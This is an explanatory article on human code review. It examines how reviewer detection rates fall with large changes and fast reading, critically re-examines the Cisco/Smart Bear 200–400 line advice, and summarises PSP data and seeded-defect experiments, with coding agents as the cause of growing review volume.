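# Human code review of large AI-generated changes: reviewer capacity and missed defects

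## What code review is and how its success is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a software change, usually before it enters the shared body of code (the codebase). Many companies and open-source projects review code in some form, and some require review for nearly every change. According to long-standing industry advice, reviewers do worse once a change passes roughly 200 to 400 lines, but that advice dates from when people typed the code. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and submit code with little step-by-step direction, can now produce changes faster than people can read them. Judging whether reviewers still catch what they once caught is hard without knowing what they do, what they look for, and how to find out what they missed.

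### From submission to merge

The unit of review is the pull request, a set of code changes that an author proposes to merge into a project. Some companies call it a "diff" or "changelist". Suppose a developer at an online shop changes how the site computes delivery charges. She edits four files, writes a short description of what she changed and why, and opens a pull request. Her colleagues see the old and new text compared, with added and deleted lines in different colours.

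Automated checks usually run before or alongside human review. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works at Google. Software runs the tests related to a change and checks its style, and a developer who wants to proceed despite a failure must override it explicitly. Tests run the code and compare the result with an expected one, so they expose only problems somebody thought to test for.

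The author then picks one or more reviewers, often with help from a tool that suggests people who recently worked on the same files. The reviewers comment on particular lines ("what happens if the basket is empty?"). The author replies or revises the code and uploads a new version, and they repeat this until the reviewers are satisfied. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a reviewer can submit a review as a comment, an approval or a request for changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Administrators can block merging until someone approves.

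Google's book chapter on code review describes three kinds of approval: an engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what the author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the code belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that it follows good style. In most reviews, one person gives all three approvals.

Google's records also give a sense of the scale people built code review for. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million changes from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of revision. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Google's median change was smaller than the earlier medians the paper cites, which were 44 lines at the chipmaker AMD and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent.

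### From inspection meetings to review tools

Code review began as a much more laborious procedure. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described IBM's version. A team of about four people, typically a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester, prepared individually and then met. One of them talked the group through the work, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others looked for errors. The moderator recorded and classified each error, and the team left solutions for later. The author then made the repairs and the moderator checked them. If the repairs touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan estimated that the whole process took a four-person team in systems programming about 90 to 100 person-hours.

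Formal inspection took more resources than most organisations wanted to spend on every change. Meetings were hard to schedule, and *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby et al., 2014) adds that tight deadlines made reviews easy to ignore. Open-source projects, whose members rarely worked in the same building, developed a lighter form in which contributors emailed their changes to a list and others replied when they had time. Tools such as Critique at Google, CodeFlow at Microsoft and GitHub's pull requests later gave this exchange more structure. Researchers call the result "modern code review", meaning review that is informal, tool-based, asynchronous and concerned with changes rather than whole programs. Formal inspection is still used where failure would have severe consequences. NASA's software engineering handbook still recommends peer reviews or inspections for all components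 related to safety and mission success.

Fagan's team knew that it had covered every piece of logic because somebody had talked it through aloud. The lighter modern form of review lost that assurance along with the meeting. A reviewer now approves a change with a click, and the approval looks the same whether they studied every line or none. Approving a change without really reading it is called rubber-stamping, and the record of a pull request seldom reveals it.

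### What review is for

Finding defects is the reason people most often give for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% ranked it as their first motivation. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning clearer, more consistent code. Respondents also valued finding better alternative designs, sharing knowledge, and keeping the team aware of what its members are changing.

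Reviewers' actual comments had a different balance. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 of them and found that 29% concerned code improvements and only 14% concerned defects. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 dealt with logical issues such as a wrong condition, and five dealt with security. Difficulty understanding the code may explain the low share of defect comments. In interviews, reviewers said that understanding a change was their main difficulty, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding. A reviewer who does not fully understand the code can still comment on its formatting. In later work at the same company, Czerwonka, Greiler and colleagues, in *CodeFlow*, reported that a similar share of comments, 15%, related to bugs and at least half related to maintainability.

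An early Google employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary.

Review also spreads responsibility, because a second person has agreed to the change and the team can see who. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that engineers described accountability as shared when colleagues reviewed their code, but as private when a large language model gave the feedback. A count of defects doesn't measure the shared accountability an organisation loses if its reviewers stop reading closely.

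### Functional and maintainability defects

A functional defect changes what the program does. A maintainability defect leaves the behaviour alone but makes the code harder to read, modify or extend. Here is a function with a functional defect, meant to decide whether a customer may withdraw money:

```python
def can_withdraw(balance, amount):
    return amount < balance
```

A customer with exactly 100 in the account cannot withdraw 100, because the comparison should be `<=`. The next version behaves correctly and has a maintainability defect instead:

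```python
def check(a, b):
    return b <= a
```

Nobody can tell from the names what the function checks or which number is the balance. The next developer to use it may well pass the two numbers in the wrong order, which would be a functional defect. The two kinds of defect are therefore less distinct than their definitions suggest.

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, measured the split between maintainability and functional defects. They studied nine reviews at an engineering-design software company and 23 reviews by university students. Mäntylä sat in on the company's meetings and recorded them, while the students handed in written logs. The company reviews yielded 388 defects and the student reviews 371, and about 75% of the findings did not affect the software's visible behaviour. With false alarms removed, maintainability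 defects made up 77% of the findings at the company and 85% among the students. Mäntylä and Lassenius had set out to test an earlier industrial study by Siy and Votta, which found 60% maintainability defects, 18% functional defects and 22% false alarms.

These percentages cover only the defects that reviewers found, so they don't show how many functional defects reviewers missed. Developers had also tested their code before review, which removed some functional defects. The industrial data come from a single company, and one researcher classified nearly all the defects, although a second independently classified 95 and agreed on 82% of them. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) still uses much the same functional types, such as logic, validation and timing, to sort reviewers' comments on pull requests from coding agents.

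### Four measures of a review

Detection rate is the share of the defects present in a change that reviewers find. Fagan used the same ratio under the name "error detection efficiency":

detection rate = defects found in review ÷ defects present before review × 100%

Found-defect density is the number of defects found per thousand lines of code (kLOC) reviewed. Defects found per hour is the same count divided by the hours spent reviewing. Escaped defects are those still present in a change after people have reviewed and merged it.

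For example, a 500-line pull request might contain 10 defects. A reviewer reads it in one hour and finds four, and the author fixes those four and merges the change. The detection rate is 40%, the found-defect density is 8 per kLOC, the reviewer found four defects per hour, and six defects escaped. The table compares this review with two invented variations.

| | Original review | Same change, slower reading | Change with more defects |
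|---|---|---|---|
| Lines reviewed | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Defects present | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Hours spent | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Defects found | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Found-defect density (per kLOC) | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Defects found per hour | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Escaped defects | 6 | 4 | 32 |

The slower reading finds fewer defects per hour, but it also misses fewer. A manager who saw only defect density and hourly yield would pick the review in the last column as the best of the three, even though the reviewer missed four of every five defects. Both figures rise when the code is worse, so neither can substitute for detection rate unless the changes being compared started out about equally faulty.

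Defect counts also depend on how "defect" is defined. Mäntylä and Lassenius identify three definitions in the research literature: anything that makes a program fail, any incorrect code, and any departure from good quality. The same review can score several times higher under the broadest definition than under the narrowest. A lack of comments is ambiguous too. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests drew no comments, presumably because some were fine and others went unread.

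### Estimating what reviewers missed

Detection rate is hard to measure on real projects because the denominator is the total number of defects in a new change, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Fagan's best-known figure, an inspection efficiency of 82%, illustrates the problem. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing before the acceptance stage found eight more, and none appeared during acceptance testing or six months of use. Fagan divided 38 by 46, but that total includes only the errors discovered by then. If another ten per thousand statements had gone undiscovered, the true rate would have been 68%. Such a figure is best treated as an upper bound, and it takes months to obtain.

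Researchers have three main substitutes, and each gives a partial view.

One way to measure the success of code review is to seed defects. Experimenters insert known mistakes into code, ask people to review it, and count how many they find. This gives a detection rate and lets the experimenters vary one thing at a time, such as the length of the change. But the rate applies to the seeded defects, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and participants usually know they are in a study and will never have to maintain the code.

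Another approach starts from bug fixes. Researchers use the project's history to find which earlier change last modified the faulty lines, then check whether anyone reviewed that change. This method uses real defects and real reviews, but it omits defects that nobody has noticed yet, which makes recent or rarely used code look more reliable than it is. It can also fail to identify the change that caused a bug. If the bug was a missing check, for example, there is no faulty line to trace. Agent-written code also has only a short history to study. *AIDev* (2026), which presents a dataset of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, lists as an open question which merged changes survive without a reversal or an urgent fix.

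The third substitute is to scan merged code with analysis tools that search for suspicious patterns. This method can cover thousands of pull requests and find problems before users report them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) applied one such tool, SonarQube, to bug fixes written by agents and concluded that a successful merge is not sufficient evidence of quality. However, scanners raise false alarms and recognise only the patterns in their rule sets. A scanner can flag a password in the source code, but it would not flag the `can_withdraw` function above, because the code does not state what the bank intended.

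### Coding agents and AI reviewers

Until recently, the effort of writing code limited how much of it reached reviewers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) quotes a commit to the open-source project Ghostty, according to which agentic programming "has eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. The same study examined documents from vendors, maintainers and others about problems with pull requests in the age of agents. The most common complaint was too little review capacity, which appeared in 35 documents from 24 sources. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also describes review as a bottleneck, because AI systems write code faster than people can review it.

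More changes mean more missed defects, even if reviewers get no worse. At a detection rate of 40%, reviewers miss 60 defects in ten pull requests like the one in the example, and 120 in twenty. Keeping the number at 60 would require a detection rate of 70%, from reviewers who now have half as much time for each change. Reviewers can also rely less on what they know about the author. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a reviewer can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and varies unpredictably.

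One response is to automate the reading as well, using AI reviewers that comment on a pull request or give a verdict on it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that they should replace human inspection, notes that an agent can take in the full files, the tests and the history of every function a change touches, then write a fix and run the tests. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified the comments of one product, CodeRabbit, and found that 75.9% concerned functional matters, nearly the reverse of the human pattern. Rejection rates were about 56% for both functional and maintainability comments, so somebody still had to read the comments and decide which to believe.

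## Industrial measurements behind the 200 to 400 line limit

The advice to keep reviews under 200 to 400 lines comes largely from one industrial study, which the software company Smart Bear ran with a team at Cisco Systems and finished in 2006. The advice on reading speed that usually accompanies it originated earlier, in formal inspection, where the recommended speeds were much slower.

### Reading rates in formal inspection

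*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) gives a typical set of numerical rules for Fagan's method. Each of four inspectors prepares alone, reading about 100 lines of code an hour and never more than 200. The team then meets for no more than two hours and goes through about 125 lines an hour, with a maximum of 250.

These rules imply a size limit of 250 lines, since that is how much two hours at 125 lines an hour would cover. Smart Bear's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* likewise describes Fagan's procedure as a method for reviewing up to 250 lines. Under these rules, a 1,000-line pull request would need ten hours of preparation from each inspector and four full meetings.

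Even then, the research on the rules was contradictory as a whole, according to Paulk, though he cites an industrial study by Weller in which preparation rate and familiarity with the product mattered most. He also records Fagan's reply that many of the unfavourable studies examined inspections that had not followed the rules.

### The Cisco study

The Cisco team made MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system. Smart Bear summarised the study in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. They used Smart Bear's review tool, Code Collaborator, in which reviewers logged defects separately from ordinary comments. Developers could add a change to the codebase only after its reviewers agreed that no defects remained. The tool automatically recorded the lines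 under review, the hours spent and the defects logged.

Smart Bear drew several rules from the data:

- Review fewer than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The article calls 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.
- Read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.
- Stop after 60 to 90 minutes.
- Expect to find about 15 defects an hour.

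The top recommended speed is twice the ceiling for a formal inspection meeting.

The blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* summarises and quotes the full account in Smart Bear's book. The study counted as a "defect" any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name counted as much as a corrected calculation. The analysts did not fully trust the tool's defect log, so they picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions to count defects themselves. They counted an average of 32 defects per thousand lines of code, and none in 61% of the reviews.

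The 3.2 million lines are harder to interpret. They average 1,280 lines for each of the 2,500 reviews, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few enormous reviews could have raised the average, and so could the way Smart Bear counted lines. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that for code review it was important to include "all lines in a file", because reviewers often find problems in comments. He was arguing against counting only executable lines, and his answer doesn't make clear whether Smart Bear counted every line of an edited file or only the changed lines. If it counted every line, a 400-line limit in the Cisco data is not equivalent to the limit of 400 changed lines that teams apply to pull requests today.

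Smart Bear also had a commercial interest in the results. A customer page on its site calls them SmartBear and Cisco's "joint findings", but according to the AgileConnection article, Smart Bear produced the analysis from the tool's reports. Smart Bear concluded that lightweight review finds as many defects as formal inspection in far less time. According to the blog post, that comparison had no control group, because nobody formally inspected the same code.

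### Authors who annotate their changes

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had written notes for the reviewers before the review began, explaining how the change was organised and why. Reviewers found very few defects in these changes, never more than 30 per kLOC and most often none.

The AgileConnection article gives two possible explanations. Writing the notes may have made authors rethink their work and fix mistakes before the review. Or the notes may have made reviewers less critical, so that they checked that the code called a certain function, as the note said, but not whether it should. Smart Bear examined 300 annotated reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code.

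This is reasonable evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, but it doesn't show how many defects they missed. The blog post leans towards the pessimistic explanation and calls for data on how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, which Smart Bear did not supply. Authors also chose whether to write notes, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, or their changes may have been simpler.

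### Two explanations for the same chart

Smart Bear based its size limit on a chart in which the density of defects found falls steeply once a review passes 200 lines. It treated density as a measure of review effectiveness. The AgileConnection article justifies this with an example of two reviewers who read the same code, where the one who finds more defects has done better. That reasoning is sound for the same code, but the analysts used defects per line to compare reviews of different code, and that figure also rises when the code is worse. The effect could be large, since the article gives typical figures of 50 or more defects per kLOC in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code.

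Two invented teams show why this matters. In both, reviewers find 40 defects per kLOC in 100-line changes and 10 per kLOC in 1,000-line changes. The first team has overwhelmed reviewers: every change holds 50 defects per kLOC, and the detection rate falls from 80% for small changes to 20% for large ones. The other team has cleaner large changes: detection stays at 80% throughout, but the large changes hold only 12.5 defects per kLOC. (Fractions of a defect are averages over many changes.)

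| | 100-line change, either team | 1,000-line change, overwhelmed reviewers | 1,000-line change, cleaner code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present per kLOC | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Defects present | 5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Defects found | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Found-defect density (per kLOC) | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Escaped defects | 1 | 40 | 2.5 |

A chart of found-defect density against change size would look the same for both teams. If the team with overwhelmed reviewers split each 1,000-line change into ten 100-line changes, escaped defects would fall from 40 to 10, but the team with cleaner code would gain nothing by splitting.

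Larger pieces of code may have fewer defects per line than smaller ones. Paulk cites several studies that found this for modules, though a module is a finished component and not a change to one. Small changes may also cluster in difficult code. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that defect density is useful for finding risky files, where even a small edit is likely to introduce a bug. He added that managers give such work to their best people and that reviewers then check it especially carefully. By his account, a high defect density partly reflects difficult code and close review, whatever the size of the change.

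Smart Bear also took low defect density in large changes as a sign that reviewers had missed defects, but in annotated changes as a sign that there were few defects to find. Both conclusions may be correct, but the density figures can't establish either. The analysts did read a sample of the reviews of annotated changes, but the article describes no similar check for the large ones.

Patterns from 2006 may be a poor guide to coding agents. A person's 1,000-line change might contain a lot of routine code or have taken weeks of careful work, but an agent can produce 1,000 lines almost as easily as 100.

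### Time spent and defects found

Density is tied to reading speed by arithmetic:

defects found per kLOC = defects found per hour ÷ kLOC read per hour

According to the account quoted in the blog post, Cisco's reviewers found defects at a roughly constant hourly rate, whatever the size of the review. If that rate were the 15 an hour that Smart Bear tells people to expect, someone reading 300 lines an hour would find 50 defects per 1,000 lines, someone reading 500 would find 30, and someone reading 1,000 would find 15. Defects found per line would fall smoothly as reading speed rose, with no specific speed at which review stopped working.

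The curve crosses the study's average defect density of 32 per kLOC at about 470 lines an hour. Smart Bear warns against fast reading because density was below average in 87% of cases above 450 lines an hour. The speed limit may therefore be little more than the point where a smooth curve passes the average.

The hourly defect rate can't have been strictly constant, because most of the sampled reviews found nothing. A constant rate is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that reading speed had no clear relationship to the amount of code. If neither defects per hour nor lines per hour changes with size, defect density cannot change with size either. The study noted an exception that may explain part of the pattern, which is that a few small reviews had unusually high hourly rates. Very small changes can also produce extreme densities. A single requested edit to a ten-line change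 counts as 100 defects per kLOC, and a 1,000-line change would need 100 edits to match it.

An earlier study at Lucent also suggests that time matters more than size. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) analysed 340 reviews, including 101 code reviews, at the company's optical networking centre in Nuremberg. The median code review covered 1,450 non-comment lines and found 14 defects. The researchers used path analysis, a set of linked regressions, to separate the direct effect of size on defects found from its indirect effect through preparation time.

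In code reviews, an increase of one standard deviation in preparation effort went with an increase of 0.56 standard deviations in defects found, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding coefficient for the direct link between code size and defects found was only 0.13 and was not statistically significant. Larger code got more preparation, but the link was weak, with a coefficient of 0.29.

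If reviewers find roughly as many defects as their time allows, and that time barely grows with the size of the code, defect density will fall almost automatically as size increases. A team that finds 14 defects in 1,000 lines and 14 in 2,000 lines has a density of 14 per kLOC in the first case and 7 in the second. Laitenberger and colleagues urge caution about an earlier study by Christenson because it used size on both sides of its equation. The same caution applies to Smart Bear's chart, which plots defects per line against lines.

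The Lucent study counted the defects reviewers found, but it acknowledges that a high count may indicate either good reviewing or bad code. It also combined all the reviewers' preparation time into one total, so it could not show whether a team should recruit more reviewers or give the existing ones more time.

### Session length

The advice to stop after an hour is weakly supported. The AgileConnection article derives it from the other two limits, a maximum of 400 lines and a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. But the one-hour limit doesn't follow from these, because a reviewer who reads 400 lines at the slower speed of 200 an hour respects both and takes two hours.

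The article adds that many other studies, none of which it names, support the one-hour limit, and that people's performance at any task requiring concentration is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes. It then argues that the whole study is more credible because the limit it derived matches this common knowledge.

Smart Bear's white paper, *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, makes a stronger claim, that after about an hour reviewers "simply wear out and stop finding additional defects". According to the full account, as the blog post quotes it, detection rates "plummet" after 90 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the same study's claim of a constant hourly rate across all reviews, unless very few reviews ran that long.

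Research on formal inspections offers less support than the article implies. *Factors affecting design inspection effectiveness in software development* (Raz and Yaung, 1997) studied inspections of designs rather than code. Laitenberger and colleagues summarise its result as showing that reviews without enough preparation were not fully effective. That is evidence against spending too little time, but it doesn't show that reviewers should stop after an hour.

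In NASA's data, by contrast, longer inspection meetings found more defects. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects and tested the agency's rule that meetings should last less than two hours. The 644 inspections that kept to the rule found an average of 7.1 defects, while the 36 that broke it found an average of 23.6. The longer meetings also found more defects per page, though fewer per hour of effort.

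Some of those long meetings were probably several shorter ones added together. Shull and Seaman suspected this and discarded any meeting time above four hours. The data cover requirements, designs and test plans as well as code, and teams may have met for longer because the material was worse. Defects found per hour may have fallen because inspectors got tired or because they found the easy defects first. Either way, they were still finding defects. A reviewer with a large change may well benefit from a break after an hour, provided she comes back and reads the rest.

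### Review speed and detection rate

The best field evidence on reading speed comes from developers who reviewed their own code. The Personal Software Process (PSP) is a training course in which each developer writes a series of programs and logs every defect and the stage at which they found it. Because developers compile and test their code after reviewing it, researchers can count many of the defects the review missed and estimate its detection rate.

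Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two PSP data sets of 371 and 246 programs. Review speed significantly affected defect detection even after they controlled for each developer's ability and other features of the work. Developers who reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code.

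Paulk's earlier dissertation, which also used PSP data, compares reviews above and below the recommended limit. It includes data on team inspections at an organisation that maintained a high-reliability system and had spent years refining its procedures.

| Reviews analysed by Paulk | Number | Speed limit (lines per hour) | Detection rate above the limit | Detection rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
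| Developers' own C programs | 613 | 200 | 42% | 52% |
| Developers' own C++ programs | 330 | 200 | 44% | 53% |
| Team inspections | 162 | 250 | 72% | 61% |

The differences for personal reviews are statistically significant. Developers who reviewed more slowly found about ten percentage points more of the known defects, a useful gain but a much smaller difference than the popular advice suggests. Whether a developer kept to the limit explained only about 2% of the variation in detection rates. Paulk found no clear speed at which performance improved sharply, and suggested that organisations set the rate for each person or by weighing costs against benefits.

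Slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 adds five hours of reading per thousand lines. In his regression model, the slower pace is associated with a gain of roughly 15 percentage points in defect detection for C programs and 10 for C++. Program size had no detectable effect once the model included reading speed. This is direct evidence against a separate size effect, but only for the range of program sizes in a training course's exercises, which may have included few programs as long as the pull requests that now worry reviewers.

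The team inspections show the opposite pattern, with a higher detection rate for fast inspections. However, the difference is not statistically significant, and only 31 of the 162 inspections exceeded the limit. Paulk suggests that the organisation had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one made little difference. Teams may also have moved faster through code they already knew well.

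NASA's records are similarly inconsistent. Shull and Seaman found that inspections before 1995 uncovered about twice as many defects when inspectors kept to the recommended number of pages per hour (15.6 versus 7.4). From 1995 onwards, the figures were nearly the same (4.4 versus 4.1). These are counts of defects found, so the two explanations for the Cisco chart could also apply here.

The PSP results may not fully apply to ordinary code review, because the developers were checking their own work and already understood it, whereas someone reviewing a colleague's change has to work out what it is for. The developers also chose their own review speed. Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for ability, but a developer who reads slowly on a given day may also be more rested or more interested. As with Fagan's 82%, any defects that were never found would make the true detection rates lower than the estimates.

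Random assignment would deal with self-selection, and researchers have used it in industry. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also randomised the number of reviewers on a team, the number of teams that inspected each piece of code, and whether the author had to repair defects between two inspections. Laitenberger and colleagues take the results to suggest that cutting a team from four reviewers to two may save considerable effort without reducing effectiveness. However, Porter and colleagues did not randomise code size or reading speed, and researchers have used laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of change size.

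### How the popular figures spread

Many guides state that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes will find 70 to 90% of the defects. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* still makes this claim, right after describing the Cisco study. Smart Bear's older white paper also says that a reviewer should find seven to nine defects out of ten. Neither document gives a source for the figure.

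The Cisco study could not have produced the detection rate, because it counted only the defects that reviewers found. Smart Bear's white paper defines defect density as how many defects "we find", "not how many there are". The 2006 summary article contains no detection rate.

Smart Bear's detection rate may have come from research on formal inspection. Paulk cites peer review detection rates from 30% to over 90%, with Fagan's work at the upper end. If so, Smart Bear took a figure from small teams reading perhaps 125 lines an hour and applied it to lone reviewers reading up to 400. The white paper calls the detection rate "yield", which is also a PSP term, but the PSP results fall short of 70%. At the recommended speed, the developers Kemerer and Paulk studied found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. A later analysis of PSP data, *Quality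 Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design.

Other claims changed as people repeated them. Smart Bear's white paper charts density against reading speed, but the caption says that effectiveness falls when more than 500 lines "are under review", which turns a limit on speed into a limit on size. Atlassian's *Code review best practices* says that most bugs "are found in the first 200 lines", but the Cisco study compared short reviews with long ones and did not report where in a long review the defects turned up. RhodeCode's *Code Review*, the documentation for another review tool, repeats the warning about reading faster than 450 lines an hour and attributes its advice only to "various sources".

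The abstract of *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025) does not report a relationship between the size of a change and the defects that reviewers found in it, although this newer and much larger study is sometimes cited as confirmation of the size limit. The study examined 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects. It used language models to score the quality of the pull requests against six software engineering competencies, then tested whether the models could improve the written descriptions. For one experiment, the researchers deliberately degraded human-written descriptions and had a model improve them. The 38 software professionals who took part preferred the improved versions to the originals.

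## Controlled experiments on change size, order and memory

The Cisco data could not show whether reviewers missed more in large reviews or had less to find. Experiments with seeded defects can show this, because the researchers know which defects they put into each change.

Seeding also lets experimenters test the same defects under different conditions. They can move a faulty file from the top of a pull request to the bottom, or split the pull request in two, and randomly assign reviewers to each version. Size is harder to isolate, because a 500-line change contains code that a 30-line change does not, and the extra code may be easier or harder to review than the rest.

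### Detection in small and large changes

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* reports the main experiment on size, which Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli ran in 2017. Fifty developers completed it, 46 of them professionals. They reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor none of them had worked on, in a browser tool that showed the old and new code side by side. Everyone reviewed a small change first as a warm-up, then two large ones in random order. They had no time limit.

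The researchers seeded most of the defects and left in a few that were already there. Some were simple, such as a missing boundary check, and others were hard, such as a variable that the author had forgotten to adjust in a complex algorithm. Participants had to look only for functional defects. A comment counted as a find if it was in the right place and could have alerted the author to the problem, so a complaint about style on a faulty line did not count.

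The table gives the averages. The detection rates for the two large changes and all the reading speeds are calculated from the published averages.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Review time (minutes) | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
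| Reading speed (lines per hour) | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |

Participants found a much smaller share of the defects in the large changes, which they also read much faster. Change A was about 16 times as long as the small change, but they spent less than three times as much time on it. The experiment shows what happens when people review a larger change at the speed they choose, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of reading speed.

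The two large changes, A and B, had the same detection rate, although A was twice as long. Much of A was moved code, while B altered the logic of the editor's search feature. A line-count limit would treat A as much harder to review than B.

Average detection rates also depend on which defects the researchers chose, so Baum and colleagues compared one type that appeared in both the small change and change A, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 76% of participants found it. Change A had two such defects, and between 32% and 40% of participants found each one, depending on the defect and on whether they reviewed A before or after B. Among the 25 people who reviewed A first, ten found the defect in the small change but missed a particular one of the two in A, and nobody found that one but missed the defect in the small change.

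This is the best laboratory evidence that reviewers miss more defects in larger changes, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the small change always came first, when participants were freshest. They did flag later on, spending an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second. But they caught about as many swaps in change A when it came last as when it came earlier, which suggests that tiredness was not the main cause of the missed defects.

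The code was also unusually bad. Three defects in 31 lines is 97 per thousand lines, three times the average Smart Bear counted in its sample of Cisco reviews, and one participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". The prizes may have encouraged skimming, because only people who found defects at an above-average hourly rate could win one. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, and on average they had done worse in the warm-up than those who finished.

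Reviewing time best predicted how many defects a participant found overall. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with finding about one more of the 22 defects, which fits the earlier Lucent finding that preparation time mattered more than the amount of code. Participants who took longer may also have been more careful in other ways.

### Working memory and delocalised defects

Baum and colleagues suspected that large changes overload reviewers' working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. Reviewers are then most likely to miss delocalised defects, which they can see only by connecting code in several separate places.

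The swap in the small change is an example. The change lets users of jEdit rearrange the columns in a list of files. One file defines an operation that moves a column and expects its old position, then its new one:

```java
void columnMoved(int from, int to)
```

Another file uses that operation when somebody drags a column:

```java
columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

The positions are swapped. If a user drags the second column to fifth place, the program tries to move the fifth column to second place. Each line looks fine by itself. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to remember the order of the two values while reading the other file, or suspect a mistake and go back to check.

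The small change had only three separate parts, so only three pairs of parts might conflict, which is manageable. Change A had 15 parts and 105 possible pairs, and change B had 21 parts and 210 possible pairs. Nobody checks every pair, and experienced developers can remember several related lines as a single unit. But a reviewer doesn't know which details will matter later, and may have forgotten the crucial one 12 parts further on.

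The researchers tested memory by asking participants to memorise sequences of letters while doing sums, and 45 agreed. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects, with a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For all other defects, the correlation was almost exactly zero. A good memory seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalised defects, but some people with high scores still found few. Time spent and regular review practice also predicted success. The three changes contained only six delocalised defects in total, so these results rest on little data.

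Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that performance dropped more for people with low memory scores when they moved from the small change to the large ones, so memory may not explain the effect of size. They could not tell whether participants were overloaded or had decided to make less effort. The remedy depends on which it was, because a tool that reduces the load on memory will do little for a reviewer who is skimming.

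### Splitting a change in two

Reviewers miss many defects in large changes, but splitting the changes might not help, because somebody still has to read all the pieces. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) tested splitting directly, though on a fairly small change. The 28 participants, who were professional developers, doctoral students and master's students, reviewed about 100 lines across seven files of JPacman, a version of an arcade game that Delft University of Technology uses for teaching. Before the review, each participant added three features to the game to get to know the code.

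The change gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved some logic that all the enemies used into one shared place. Half the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received each in its own pull request. The code and its three seeded defects were the same for both groups.

| | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
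| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time (minutes) | 13.9 | 12.7 |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more defects. The only statistically significant difference in the table is that reviewers of the split version raised fewer false alarms, which are reports of defects that did not exist. In one false alarm, a reviewer in the undivided group complained that only a single class used a certain method, when several others used it too. The difference may be because reviewers of the split version more often opened related files to see how the code fitted together, as screen recordings showed. However, there were only seven false alarms, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

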